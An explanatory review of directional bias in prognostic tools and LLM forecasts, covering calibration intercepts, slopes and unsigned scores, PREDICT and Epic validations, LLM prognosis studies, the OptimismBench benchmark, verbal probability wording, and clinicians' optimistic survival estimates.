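# Directional bias in AI prognostic advice and its effect on human decisions

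## What is a directional bias in a prognosis, and how is it measured?

A prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will develop. Clinicians have long made prognoses from experience, and many now also consult software that uses a patient's records to calculate a prognostic probability, which is the chance that the patient will have a stated outcome, such as death, within a stated time. The software ranges from regression formulas with a few inputs to neural networks and large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer in words. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals used tools based on prediction models in 2023.

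Suppose a tool gives a 71-year-old man whose lung cancer has spread a 30% risk of dying within six months. His oncologist has to decide whether to go straight to another course of chemotherapy or first hold a serious-illness conversation about his prognosis, his goals and the care he would want. She may postpone the conversation at 30% when she might not have at 40%. If 40 of every 100 patients with the same forecast die within six months, the forecast was too hopeful, but neither he nor his oncologist could have known that from his case alone.

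A directional bias in a prognosis is an error that goes the same way for patient after patient, so it does not average out. A tool is optimistic if it predicts better outcomes than occur, and pessimistic if it predicts worse ones. The bias may affect all patients or only one group. Whether it does any harm depends on how far clinicians move their own estimates toward the tool's, whether that changes what they recommend, and what the patient then chooses. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, and no single study follows a biased AI forecast through to a patient's outcome.

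### Good ranking, wrong level

Discrimination is a tool's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a tool that predicts death, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A tool that discriminates poorly gives similar risks to patients who die and those who survive.

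Random error, unlike directional bias, scatters estimates both above and below the true risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the training sample, modelling choices, measurements and source hospital. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a given woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, while the average AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. That is a lot of scatter for anyone who has to act on one estimate, but if the scatter is truly random, estimates that are too high offset those that are too low, and the average over patients stays right.

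A tool with a directional bias makes predictions that are too high or too low on average, but it can still rank patients perfectly. Suppose five equal groups of patients have true death rates of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and a tool halves each figure. It ranks the groups correctly, but it is too optimistic for every patient, and twice as many die as it predicts. This error doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, although even a woman at extreme risk would then seem not to need advanced surgery.

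This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers assess it far less often than discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The paper describes an external validation (a test on patients from a place or period that the developers had not drawn on) of two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, using two million people in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

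### One thousand patients at 30%

If a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is the sum of those probabilities, 300. If 400 die, the observed/expected ratio is 400/300, or 1.33, and the predictions were too optimistic. If 200 die, the ratio is 0.67 and the predictions were too pessimistic.

The calibration intercept expresses the same error in log odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and its logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. Analysts fit the model

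logit(observed risk) = α + logit(predicted risk)

to the validation data. The intercept, α, is the constant that has to go onto every patient's log odds before the predicted deaths add up to the observed ones. A 30% risk has a logit of −0.85 and a 40% risk a logit of −0.41, so with 400 deaths α is about +0.44. With 200 deaths it is about −0.54. For a tool that predicts death, then, a positive intercept means optimism and a negative one pessimism. The simplest form of recalibration, which adjusts a tool's probabilities to the outcomes of a new population, is to make that addition. It turns each 30% into 40% and leaves the ranking as it was.

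No fixed rule converts the ratio into the intercept. When ADNEX was tested on 894 new patients, its observed/expected ratio was 1.23, closer to 1 than the 1.33 above, but its intercept was +0.81, nearly double the earlier one. A shift in log odds changes a probability near 50% substantially but one near 0 or 100% very little, and ADNEX had given most women with benign tumours very low probabilities. The ratio is easier to explain to a clinician.

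Neither figure is very informative when developers test a tool on held-back patients from the population they built it on, because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, the average prediction will match the event rate anyway. Predictions that are too high or too low on average show up when the tool is used in a different population.

### Slope and curve

Real tools spread their patients out, and the spread can be wrong while the average is right. To check it, analysts let the predicted log odds carry a multiplier:

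logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

The multiplier *b* is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. For example, if *b* is 1.5 and *a* is 0, patients with a forecast of 80% die at a rate of 89%, and patients with a forecast of 20% die at a rate of 11%. If the two groups are the same size, the forecast number of deaths equals the actual number, but the tool is too optimistic about the sickest patients and too pessimistic about the healthiest. A slope other than 1 therefore also indicates directional bias at each end of the range.

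The constant *a* in this second model depends on the slope, so it is not the calibration intercept. The calibration intercept, which measures average error, comes from the model with the slope fixed at 1, as the formulas in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* show. Published tables do not always make clear which of the two they contain.

The calibration curve, which plots the observed proportion of events against the predicted probability, gives the fullest view of directional bias. A perfectly calibrated tool follows the diagonal. When the event is death, predictions are too optimistic wherever the curve lies above the diagonal. Smith, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk*, built models for Australians with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease that ranked patients by risk of death very well, with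 AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90. Their curves stayed near the diagonal below a predicted risk of 10%. From 10% upwards, more patients died than the models predicted, so the predictions were too optimistic for the patients at highest risk.

### When the tool predicts survival

All these signs flip if the tool predicts survival instead of death. In the example with 400 deaths, each patient has a predicted 70% chance of living, so 700 survivors are expected, but 600 survive. The observed/expected ratio is now 0.86 and the intercept is −0.44, although the tool, the patients and the excess optimism are the same. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that with two possible outcomes, the calibration curve for one is the mirror image of the curve for the other. The bias also looks smaller when measured by the ratio, because survival is the more common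 outcome and 0.86 is closer to 1 than 1.33 is.

The UB-ROSC score for cardiac arrest shows how the sign of an intercept could easily mislead. The score predicts a good outcome, the return of a heartbeat that sustains circulation. *Validation of the UB-ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested it in Taiwan and found an intercept of +0.71. This means that more patients regained circulation than the score predicted, so the score was pessimistic. The same intercept on a tool that predicts mortality would indicate optimism.

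Not all authors interpret the sign of the intercept the same way. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation of risk, though it is usually read as underestimation. Readers can compare the average predicted risk with the observed rate to see whether a tool overestimates or underestimates risk, and use the sign of the intercept as a check.

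### Scores without a sign

Many evaluations report calibration as a single figure that cannot be negative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into groups with similar predictions, takes the absolute gap between predicted and observed rates in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size. Applied to the 1,000 patients at 30%, they come out like this:

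| Deaths | Observed/expected, death | Intercept, death | Intercept, survival | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (pessimistic tool) | 0.67 | −0.54 | +0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 300 (calibrated tool) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 400 (optimistic tool) | 1.33 | +0.44 | −0.44 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.10 whether the tool predicted a hundred deaths too many or a hundred too few. The Brier score is even more misleading, because it also depends on how common death is. The pessimistic tool gets a better score than the calibrated one because fewer patients died in its row. The Brier score can fairly compare two tools on the same patients, but it doesn't show the direction of their errors.

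Without the absolute value, the ECE shows the direction of the error. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes such a signed version, first proposed for models that detect atrial fibrillation. The paper notes that errors in opposite directions cancel across groups, so a score near zero can mean either good calibration or large errors that offset each other. It recommends reading the signed and unsigned scores together.

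Machine-learning papers more often separate over-confidence from under-confidence, and *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to estimate the two components. This distinction does not show whether a prognosis is too hopeful or too gloomy, because an over-confident model, whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 100%, can be either. Such a model is too hopeful when it gives a 2% risk of death to patients who die at a rate of 10%, and too gloomy when it gives a 95% risk to patients who die at a rate of 80%.

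Unsigned scores also overestimate error in small samples. A perfectly calibrated tool has a true error of zero, but chance always pushes the estimated curve a little off the diagonal, and absolute values make every deviation positive. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show a point on a curve where the true error is 0.010 but the estimate averages 0.025. The overestimate is largest in small groups, so a tool can appear badly calibrated for a minority of patients only because the data include few of them.

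Still, an unsigned score can show that the direction of a bias has been misinterpreted. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a calibration intercept of −1.83 and interprets it as underestimation of risk, with an average prediction well below the 14.7% of women who had the condition. But it also reports an ECE of 0.341. The average gap between two sets of rates cannot exceed the sum of their averages, so an average prediction below 14.7% would have kept the ECE below 0.294. The reported figures are consistent only if the model's predicted risks were too high.

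### Opposite biases in one total

Overall measures can miss opposite biases in two groups of patients. The 1,000 patients could consist of two groups of 500, all with a forecast of 30%. If 200 die in the first group and 100 in the second, the total is 300, as predicted. The observed/expected ratio is 1.00, the intercept is 0, and even the ECE is 0, because all the patients have the same forecast and so fall into the same bin. But the ratio is 1.33 in the first group, where the tool is too optimistic, and 0.67 in the second, where it is too pessimistic.

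Neher and Wolfson found this pattern in data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attack. They fitted six models of 30-day mortality, all generally well calibrated overall, and then searched for combinations of patient characteristics where observed and predicted deaths diverged. Deaths were well above one of the fuller models' predictions among 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a long time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease, and below them among 5,993 US patients, mostly with milder presentations. Such a search will find some differences by chance, and they call their estimates exploratory, though many of the patterns recurred in patients they had set aside. Most of the groups involved three or more characteristics, so a check by age or sex alone could have missed them.

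Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for full agreement for every combination of characteristics, which they consider practically unachievable. Evaluators therefore have to choose which groups to examine.

### What one death can show

Whether the man with lung cancer dies in the second month or survives, his outcome would not show whether 30% was right. Barreñada and colleagues explain that a model's risk for an individual is the event rate among people with the same values on the model's inputs. Changing the inputs puts him in a different group with a different rate, so there may be no single true risk for the tool to find. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) uses it to explain why valid methods can give the same person very different risks.

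Outcomes in a group of patients, however, can reveal an error if the group is large enough. Suppose a tool predicts a 30% risk of death for each patient. If that risk is correct, four or more of every ten patients will die about 35% of the time, so four deaths in ten are almost no evidence of an error. With 40 deaths among 100 patients, the calibration intercept is +0.44, but its 95% confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.84, so the underestimation could be trivial or severe. With 400 deaths among 1,000, the interval narrows to roughly 0.32 to 0.57. Estimating a calibration curve takes more data than estimating a single average, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

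## Which way do AI prognostic tools lean, and why?

A validation with thousands of patients can show the direction of a tool's error with little doubt, and the breast cancer calculator PREDICT errs in both directions. PREDICT is a free website developed mainly at the University of Cambridge. It estimates a woman's chance of being alive some years after surgery, and how much chemotherapy, hormone therapy and other treatments would add to that chance. It uses regression equations, and Dutch and international guidelines recommend it for treatment decisions.

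### One calculator, two directions

*PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculator on 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over who had surgery after a diagnosis between 2005 and 2009. The calculator predicted that 81.6% would be alive after five years, but 74.4% were. At ten years, it predicted 60.3% survival, and the observed figure was 48.2%. The tool was therefore optimistic, with 1.39 times as many deaths as predicted at five years and 1.30 times as many at ten. It ranked the women by risk moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

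In Japan the error was in the opposite direction. Hashiguchi, Kouno and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0*, tested two earlier versions of PREDICT on 2,980 women who had surgery at the National Cancer Center Hospital between 2006 and 2016. Both versions predicted too many deaths, both for women whose tumours had oestrogen receptors (ER-positive) and for those whose tumours did not.

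| Patients | Version | Predicted alive at 5 years | Actually alive | Observed/expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 70 or over | 3.1 | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1.39 |
| of these, no other illness | 3.1 | 83.7% | 82.8% | 1.06 |
| of these, five or more other illnesses | 3.1 | 77.5% | 43.3% | 2.52 |
| Japanese, ER-positive | 2.2 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 0.15 |
| Japanese, ER-positive | 3.0 | 95.5% | 98.8% | 0.27 |
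| Japanese, ER-negative | 2.2 | 77.4% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
| Japanese, ER-negative | 3.0 | 86.9% | 95.8% | 0.32 |

Some of the Japanese errors look modest as survival percentages but not when counted as deaths. Version 2.2 predicted nearly seven times as many deaths among ER-positive women as occurred. Hashiguchi and colleagues nevertheless call the performance of both versions satisfactory. That is defensible for ranking patients, where the AUROC was generally above 0.80, and perhaps for version 3.0 in ER-positive women, where the forecast was off by less than four percentage points. It is harder to defend for ER-negative women, whose predicted five-year survival was 77% when about 96% survived.

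The change of direction must be due mostly to differences between the patients, not to the change of version. Version 3.1 predicts more deaths from breast cancer than version 3.0 does, so it would probably have underestimated the Japanese patients' survival even more. Yet version 3.1 overestimated survival in the Netherlands.

### Patients unlike those the tool was built on

Older women with breast cancer often die of other causes, but PREDICT has no input for other illnesses. A woman with heart failure and diabetes gets the same forecast as a healthy woman of her age with the same tumour and treatment. In the Dutch figures, predicted survival was only six percentage points lower for women with five or more other illnesses than for women with none, while actual survival was almost forty points lower. The forecast was about right for the healthiest women and too high for everyone else, so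 it overestimated survival overall.

Age seemed to matter too. The gap between predicted and actual five-year survival was 3.5 points in women under 75 and 15.9 points in those aged 85 or over. But when Wolbink and colleagues looked only at women without recorded illnesses, the gap grew much less with age, which suggests that illness explained much of the age effect. The registry had no information on other illnesses for half the women. Only 97 women had five or more, so the 34-point gap in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 44 points. Smoking data were also missing, and the researchers treated everyone as a non-smoker. Treating everyone as a smoker instead reduced the overall gap from 7.2 points to 5.1.

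The Japanese patients differed from PREDICT's original population in the opposite way. Their median age was 55, and all had surgery at one specialist hospital. Hashiguchi and colleagues also cite registry comparisons in which Japanese women survived longer than US women of other ethnicities, even after adjustment for cancer stage and receptor status. If that holds, Japanese women have a lower death rate than British women with tumours of the same size, grade and receptor status, and a formula fitted to British women will be pessimistic in Japan.

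PREDICT has been pessimistic in some Asian studies and accurate in others. In an Indian study of 2,783 women, version 2.2 underestimated five-year survival, predicting 90.0% when the observed rate was 94.8%. In 355 Malaysian patients, its prediction was almost exactly right, at 75.8% against an observed 75.2%. Version 3.0 was accurate at five years in a large Chinese cohort, and an earlier Japanese study found version 2.2 reliable overall but too pessimistic in some subgroups. A result from one hospital may not hold at another, even in the same country.

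### Survival that has improved since training

A model reflects the death rates of the period its data come from. If survival then improves, through better drugs or earlier detection, the model keeps predicting the old rates and its predictions become too pessimistic. The first version of PREDICT, from 2010, used data from about 5,000 British women who had surgery between 1999 and 2003. For version 3.0, the developers retrained it on data from more than 35,000 women diagnosed from 2000 to 2017 and added the year of diagnosis as an input to account for improved survival.

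Version 3.0 was less pessimistic than version 2.2 in the Japanese patients, as one would expect if outdated death rates were part of the problem. This is only weak evidence, though, because the developers also added smoking, progesterone receptor status and the effects of radiotherapy at the same time.

Survival does not improve for every group. Wolbink and colleagues cite research showing that relative survival among Dutch women aged 75 and over with breast cancer has been stable for two decades. The life expectancy of a 76-year-old Dutch woman rose only from 11.74 years in 2005–2009 to 12.15 in 2022. They argue from these figures that their patients, diagnosed almost twenty years ago, still represent older women today. If they are right, a model for this group would not have become much more pessimistic as its data aged.

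### Treatment hidden in the baseline

The death rates in training data also depend on the care those patients received. This matters a great deal for a tool like PREDICT, which starts from a baseline risk and subtracts the benefit of each treatment. Version 3.0 took its baseline from English registry patients, many of whom had received treatment after surgery, so the baseline already reflected some of the benefit of that treatment.

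Suppose 20% of a group of women would die within ten years after surgery alone, and treatment cuts that risk by a quarter, to 15%. If all the women in the training data had the treatment, the recorded death rate is 15%. A model that uses 15% as the untreated risk will underestimate the risk after surgery alone. It will also underestimate the risk with treatment, because it cuts the 15% by another quarter, to about 11%. And it will understate the benefit of treatment, at just under 4 percentage points instead of 5. Version 3.1 adjusted the baseline for the treatment patients had received, which raised both the predicted deaths from breast cancer and the predicted benefit of treatment.

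Treatment decisions can reflect information that a model lacks. PREDICT overestimated five-year survival by 3 percentage points among the Dutch women who had radiotherapy and by 11 points among those who did not. Doctors may have been less inclined to offer radiotherapy to frail women. If so, not having it was partly a sign of frailty, but PREDICT accounted only for the loss of the treatment's benefit. Wolbink and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding about other illnesses. A forecast can also change care in a way that makes the forecast come true, in which case the error may not show up in the figures.

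### Deaths missing from the records

Hospitals do not always learn that a former patient has died. Sicker patients are more likely to drop out of a hospital's records, so these records tend to overstate survival (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*).

The effect of unrecorded deaths depends on whether they are missing from the training data, the test data or both. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients die within a year, but the records miss 60 of those deaths. A model fitted to these records predicts a death rate of 24% and is too optimistic, with a true observed/expected ratio of 300/240, or 1.25. If evaluators test it on records with the same fault, they count 240 deaths against 240 predicted, and the tool appears perfectly calibrated. A tool that correctly predicts 300 deaths would score 0.80 on the same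 test and appear too pessimistic. Recalibrating it to such local records would make it less accurate.

Buyers of commercial tools may not be able to find out how complete the death data used in training were. Gensheimer and colleagues compared the End of Life Care Index, which the medical records company Epic supplies to hospitals to identify adults at high risk of dying within a year, with a model developed at Stanford for patients with metastatic cancer. The hospitals that contributed training data for Epic's tool supplied the dates of death, and it is unknown whether they used a high-quality source such as the US National Death Index. The Stanford model's death data came mainly from a state cancer registry that captures nearly all deaths.

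In 1,399 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer, Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.73 for death within a year, well below the 0.86 that Epic had reported for cancer patients. The Stanford model reached 0.82, but it had the advantage of being trained on patients from the same institution. Just as PREDICT leaves out some illnesses, Epic's index leaves out cancer stage, because hospitals do not reliably record it in a form the index can use.

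The index runs from 0 to 100, but Epic does not intend it as a calibrated probability. About 25% of patients with a score of 45 or more died within a year in Epic's own population, and 38% did at Stanford. A clinician who read the scores as percentages would have been too pessimistic about these patients on average in both places, since they all scored at least 45. Yet in an earlier study of 150 hospitalised cancer patients, the same research group found that the index underestimated risk compared with an oncologist's judgement. The direction of bias in a score like this depends partly on how the reader interprets it.

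### LLMs asked for a prognosis

Developers fit a model like PREDICT to patient outcomes, but they usually don't do this with an LLM. An LLM produces a probability from what it has learned from text, and nothing makes its average forecast match how often the outcome occurs in a particular hospital. The studies so far are small, and their results differ on which way LLM forecasts lean.

In *Evaluation of AI-Derived Survival Estimates Against Real-World Outcomes*, Atalah and Gümüş (2026) entered the records of 146 patients with extensive-stage small cell lung cancer into an LLM-based system. It predicted a median survival of 13.2 months, but the actual median was 10.97 months. It also slightly overestimated the time before the cancer progressed, predicting 7.2 months when the actual figure was 6.5. Errors in individual forecasts were much larger than these overall differences.

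*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* reports the opposite tendency. The researchers had four LLMs (Gemini, Llama, GPT-4 and R1) use data from 70 critically ill patients to sort them into high, intermediate and low risk of dying in hospital. The LLMs put more patients in the high-risk group than APACHE II, a standard intensive care score, and death rates in their high-risk groups were lower than APACHE II predicted. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models gave categories rather than probabilities that could be averaged and compared with the actual death rate, and because APACHE II's predictions are themselves forecasts.

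Two 2026 studies of bleeding in the brain also found leans in opposite directions. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the emergency department data and brain scans of 175 patients at a Japanese hospital and asked for the probability of a poor outcome, defined as death or at least moderate disability on leaving hospital. The LLMs ranked patients about as well as a model they had trained on 352 earlier patients from the same hospital, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 against 0.85. But 79.4% of the patients had a poor outcome, and both LLMs underestimated the risk. GPT-5's probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was worse than if it had given every patient the same 79.4%.

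The researchers then added the trained model's probability for each patient to the prompt. GPT-5's forecasts moved closer to the outcomes, but the trained model alone was still better calibrated. Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that the LLM simply anchored on the number it received. They also describe two of GPT-5's worst errors. In one, it appeared to take a harmless calcification for blood and gave a high risk to a patient who left hospital with almost no disability. In the other, motion blur obscured a large brainstem bleed, and GPT-5 gave a low risk to a patient who died. Misread scans can push a forecast either way, so these two errors do not explain why GPT-5's forecasts were too hopeful on average.

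*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan with the same condition. The outcome this time was death in hospital, and 86 patients (19.7%) died. The LLM received 18 clinical measurements for each patient and no scans. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.87, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on patients from the same hospitals.

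The study did not formally assess calibration and warns against treating its results as direct evidence of miscalibration, but its figures are enough to show which way the forecasts leaned. With the plainest prompt, the LLM gave a risk of death of at least 50% to 96.5% of the patients who died and 44% of those who survived, or about 237 patients (54% of the total). Even if each of them had received exactly 50% and everyone else 0%, the average forecast would have been 27%, well above the 19.7% who died. The LLM was therefore too pessimistic on average, and the same calculation gives the same result for the other three prompts. The most extreme results came from a prompt whose example patients had all died, which may have pushed the forecasts up.

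The two studies used different models, inputs and outcomes, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. An LLM's probabilities may follow how severe a case is without adjusting for how common the outcome is. Forecasts would then tend to be too low for a common outcome, like disability or death in the Japanese study, and too high for a less common one, like death in the Taiwanese study. If so, the same LLM could be optimistic or pessimistic depending on the question. Nobody has tested this by asking one model about both outcomes in the same patients.

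*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) covers more cancers and patient groups. It uses D-calibration, a statistical test of whether predicted survival curves match the spread of actual survival times. The LLMs failed this test in most combinations of model, cancer type and patient group. But like the unsigned scores, a failed test doesn't show whether the curves are too hopeful.

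### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure the direction of LLMs' bias without using data on actual outcomes. They used 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, projects, public policy, everyday life and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but is less sure of some topics. The researchers asked the model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate query with the same scenario, the probability that the student does not pass. They repeated each question five to ten times.

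The two answers should add up to 100. The study's measure of how far they depart from that is called Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

GPT-5.4 once gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew for this pair is 72 − 80 = −8. The researchers average Skew across all scenarios and call a model optimistic if the result is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

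By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, Skew was zero for every model, so the inconsistency appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability itself. A warning about optimism in the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's Skew by only about a third. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and these scores may not apply to them.

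The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" claim more than the measure can support. The formula can be rewritten as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, and in that form it makes no difference which answer is which. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% has a Skew of +20, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 70%. A positive Skew means only that the two answers add up to more than 100. Average answers from a smaller run of the study show how misleading the label can be:

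| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | pessimistic |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated failure more likely than success but still counts as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of the problem, noting that Skew measures internal consistency and describing GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both answers, not directional optimism. But they conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities, because its average for success is below 50. The scenarios have no real outcomes, so the correct average may not be 50.

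Skew can also miss a bias completely. If a model gives ventures an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, but only half of them succeed, the model is badly over-optimistic and its Skew is still zero. A hospital that wants to know whether an LLM is too optimistic or too pessimistic about survival still has to compare the LLM's forecasts with what happened to patients. Even the benchmark's health scenarios have little to do with prognosis, since they concern things like exercise, sleep and soda.

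The study gives better evidence about the source of the inconsistency. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat versions that developers made by training them further. The two models in each pair share an architecture and initial training, so the further training is the main difference between them. Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, went from −3.1 to +12.2, although only about 60% of the base model's answers were in a usable format. The researchers suggest that Meta's training rewarded helpfulness more and Alibaba's rewarded truthfulness more, but they have not tested this. Whatever the explanation, a hospital that switches to another LLM, or to a new version from the same developer, cannot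 assume that the new model's probabilities will have the same skew.

The sign of a model's Skew can reverse when the question changes. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action, from 0 to 100, and then how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven now had a negative Skew. GPT-5.4 went from +10.0 to −37.4 and Llama 3.3-70B from +13.1 to −69.6. A negative Skew here means only that the two recommendations add up to less than 100. Cho and Koshiyama read this as caution about acting, but it also happens when a model recommends both options weakly. The pilot is still a reason to test an LLM's advice separately from its probabilities, because an LLM that gives a patient hopeful odds will not necessarily recommend aggressive treatment.

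### From a number to a word

Patients often get a prognosis in words, and an LLM's choice of words can introduce a bias even if the underlying probability is right. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 LLMs to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The LLMs ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to assign them higher probabilities, except for fixed points like "impossible" and "even chance". The difference was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the LLMs and 37% for people.

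Suppose an LLM uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and a patient takes it to mean 18%. The patient will be too hopeful if the LLM writes that death within a year is unlikely, and too gloomy if it writes that survival beyond a year is unlikely. The direction of the bias thus depends on which outcome the sentence mentions. The mismatch may be larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones like "likely", but only by about two percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. They also note that when the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100, the total does not show which of the two is off. The same limitation applies to Skew.

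This argument assumes that an LLM uses a word for the same probability it gives when asked to define that word. The researchers tested this by giving each model a probability, having it choose a word, and later asking it to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Llama3-8B missed by 27.7 points, which is worse than always answering 50. For small models like Llama3-8B, the choice of word gives little reliable information about the probability.

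Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how LLMs put a forecast into words, the step that matters more in a clinic. They gave nine LLMs simulated forecasts and had them describe each with one of seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". In one version, the LLM played a doctor who had consulted an AI model about whether a patient had cancer. Compared with expert scales for such words, all nine tended to overstate how likely the event was. The tendency was negligible for GPT-5.4, with an average error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of the others were off by 0.24 to 0.41 on average, counting errors in both directions, enough to turn "unlikely" into "about as likely as not".

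The two studies suggest opposite biases. Petridis and colleagues' results imply that people will take an LLM's words to mean a lower probability than the LLM uses them to express, while Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that LLMs chose words that convey a higher probability than the forecast. The results may differ because one study judged the words against ordinary usage and the other against expert scales, or because most of the models in the second study were small. Neither study observed patients reading a prognosis. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the LLMs the exact probability instead of a list of simulated values, but this did not improve the choice of words for any of the nine models, so a well-calibrated tool behind the LLM would not by itself prevent the error.

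## Which way do clinicians and patients already lean?

Clinicians usually have a forecast in mind before they consult a prognostic tool. If that forecast is too hopeful, an optimistic tool will add to the error and a pessimistic one may offset it. The best-known evidence suggests that doctors are far too hopeful about dying patients. Later studies mostly find the same for patients with weeks to live, but not for those with closer to a year. The findings also differ when researchers ask for a probability instead of a length of time.

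### Hospice referrals in Chicago

In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programmes and asked how long the patient would live. They obtained forecasts from 343 doctors for 468 patients, most of whom had cancer. They counted a forecast as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. They found that 20% of forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

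Some of the low accuracy is unavoidable, because survival varies a lot even among similar patients. Suppose survival follows an exponential curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining patients dies each week. A forecaster who knew the group's exact median survival and gave that figure to everyone would be accurate only 23% of the time by this rule. But the errors would split almost evenly, with 37% of forecasts too optimistic and 40% too pessimistic. The Chicago doctors made nearly four optimistic errors for every pessimistic one, and that imbalance matters more here than their low accuracy.

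Christakis and Lamont reported that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, the average ratio of predicted to actual survival. Very early deaths raise this average sharply, because a 30-day forecast for a patient who dies after two days gives a ratio of 15. The median forecast was 77 days and the median survival was 24, a ratio of about three. But the researchers had to exclude 117 patients who died before the researchers were notified or could reach the doctor, and forecasts for those patients would probably have been too hopeful as well.

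### "How long?" and "how likely?"

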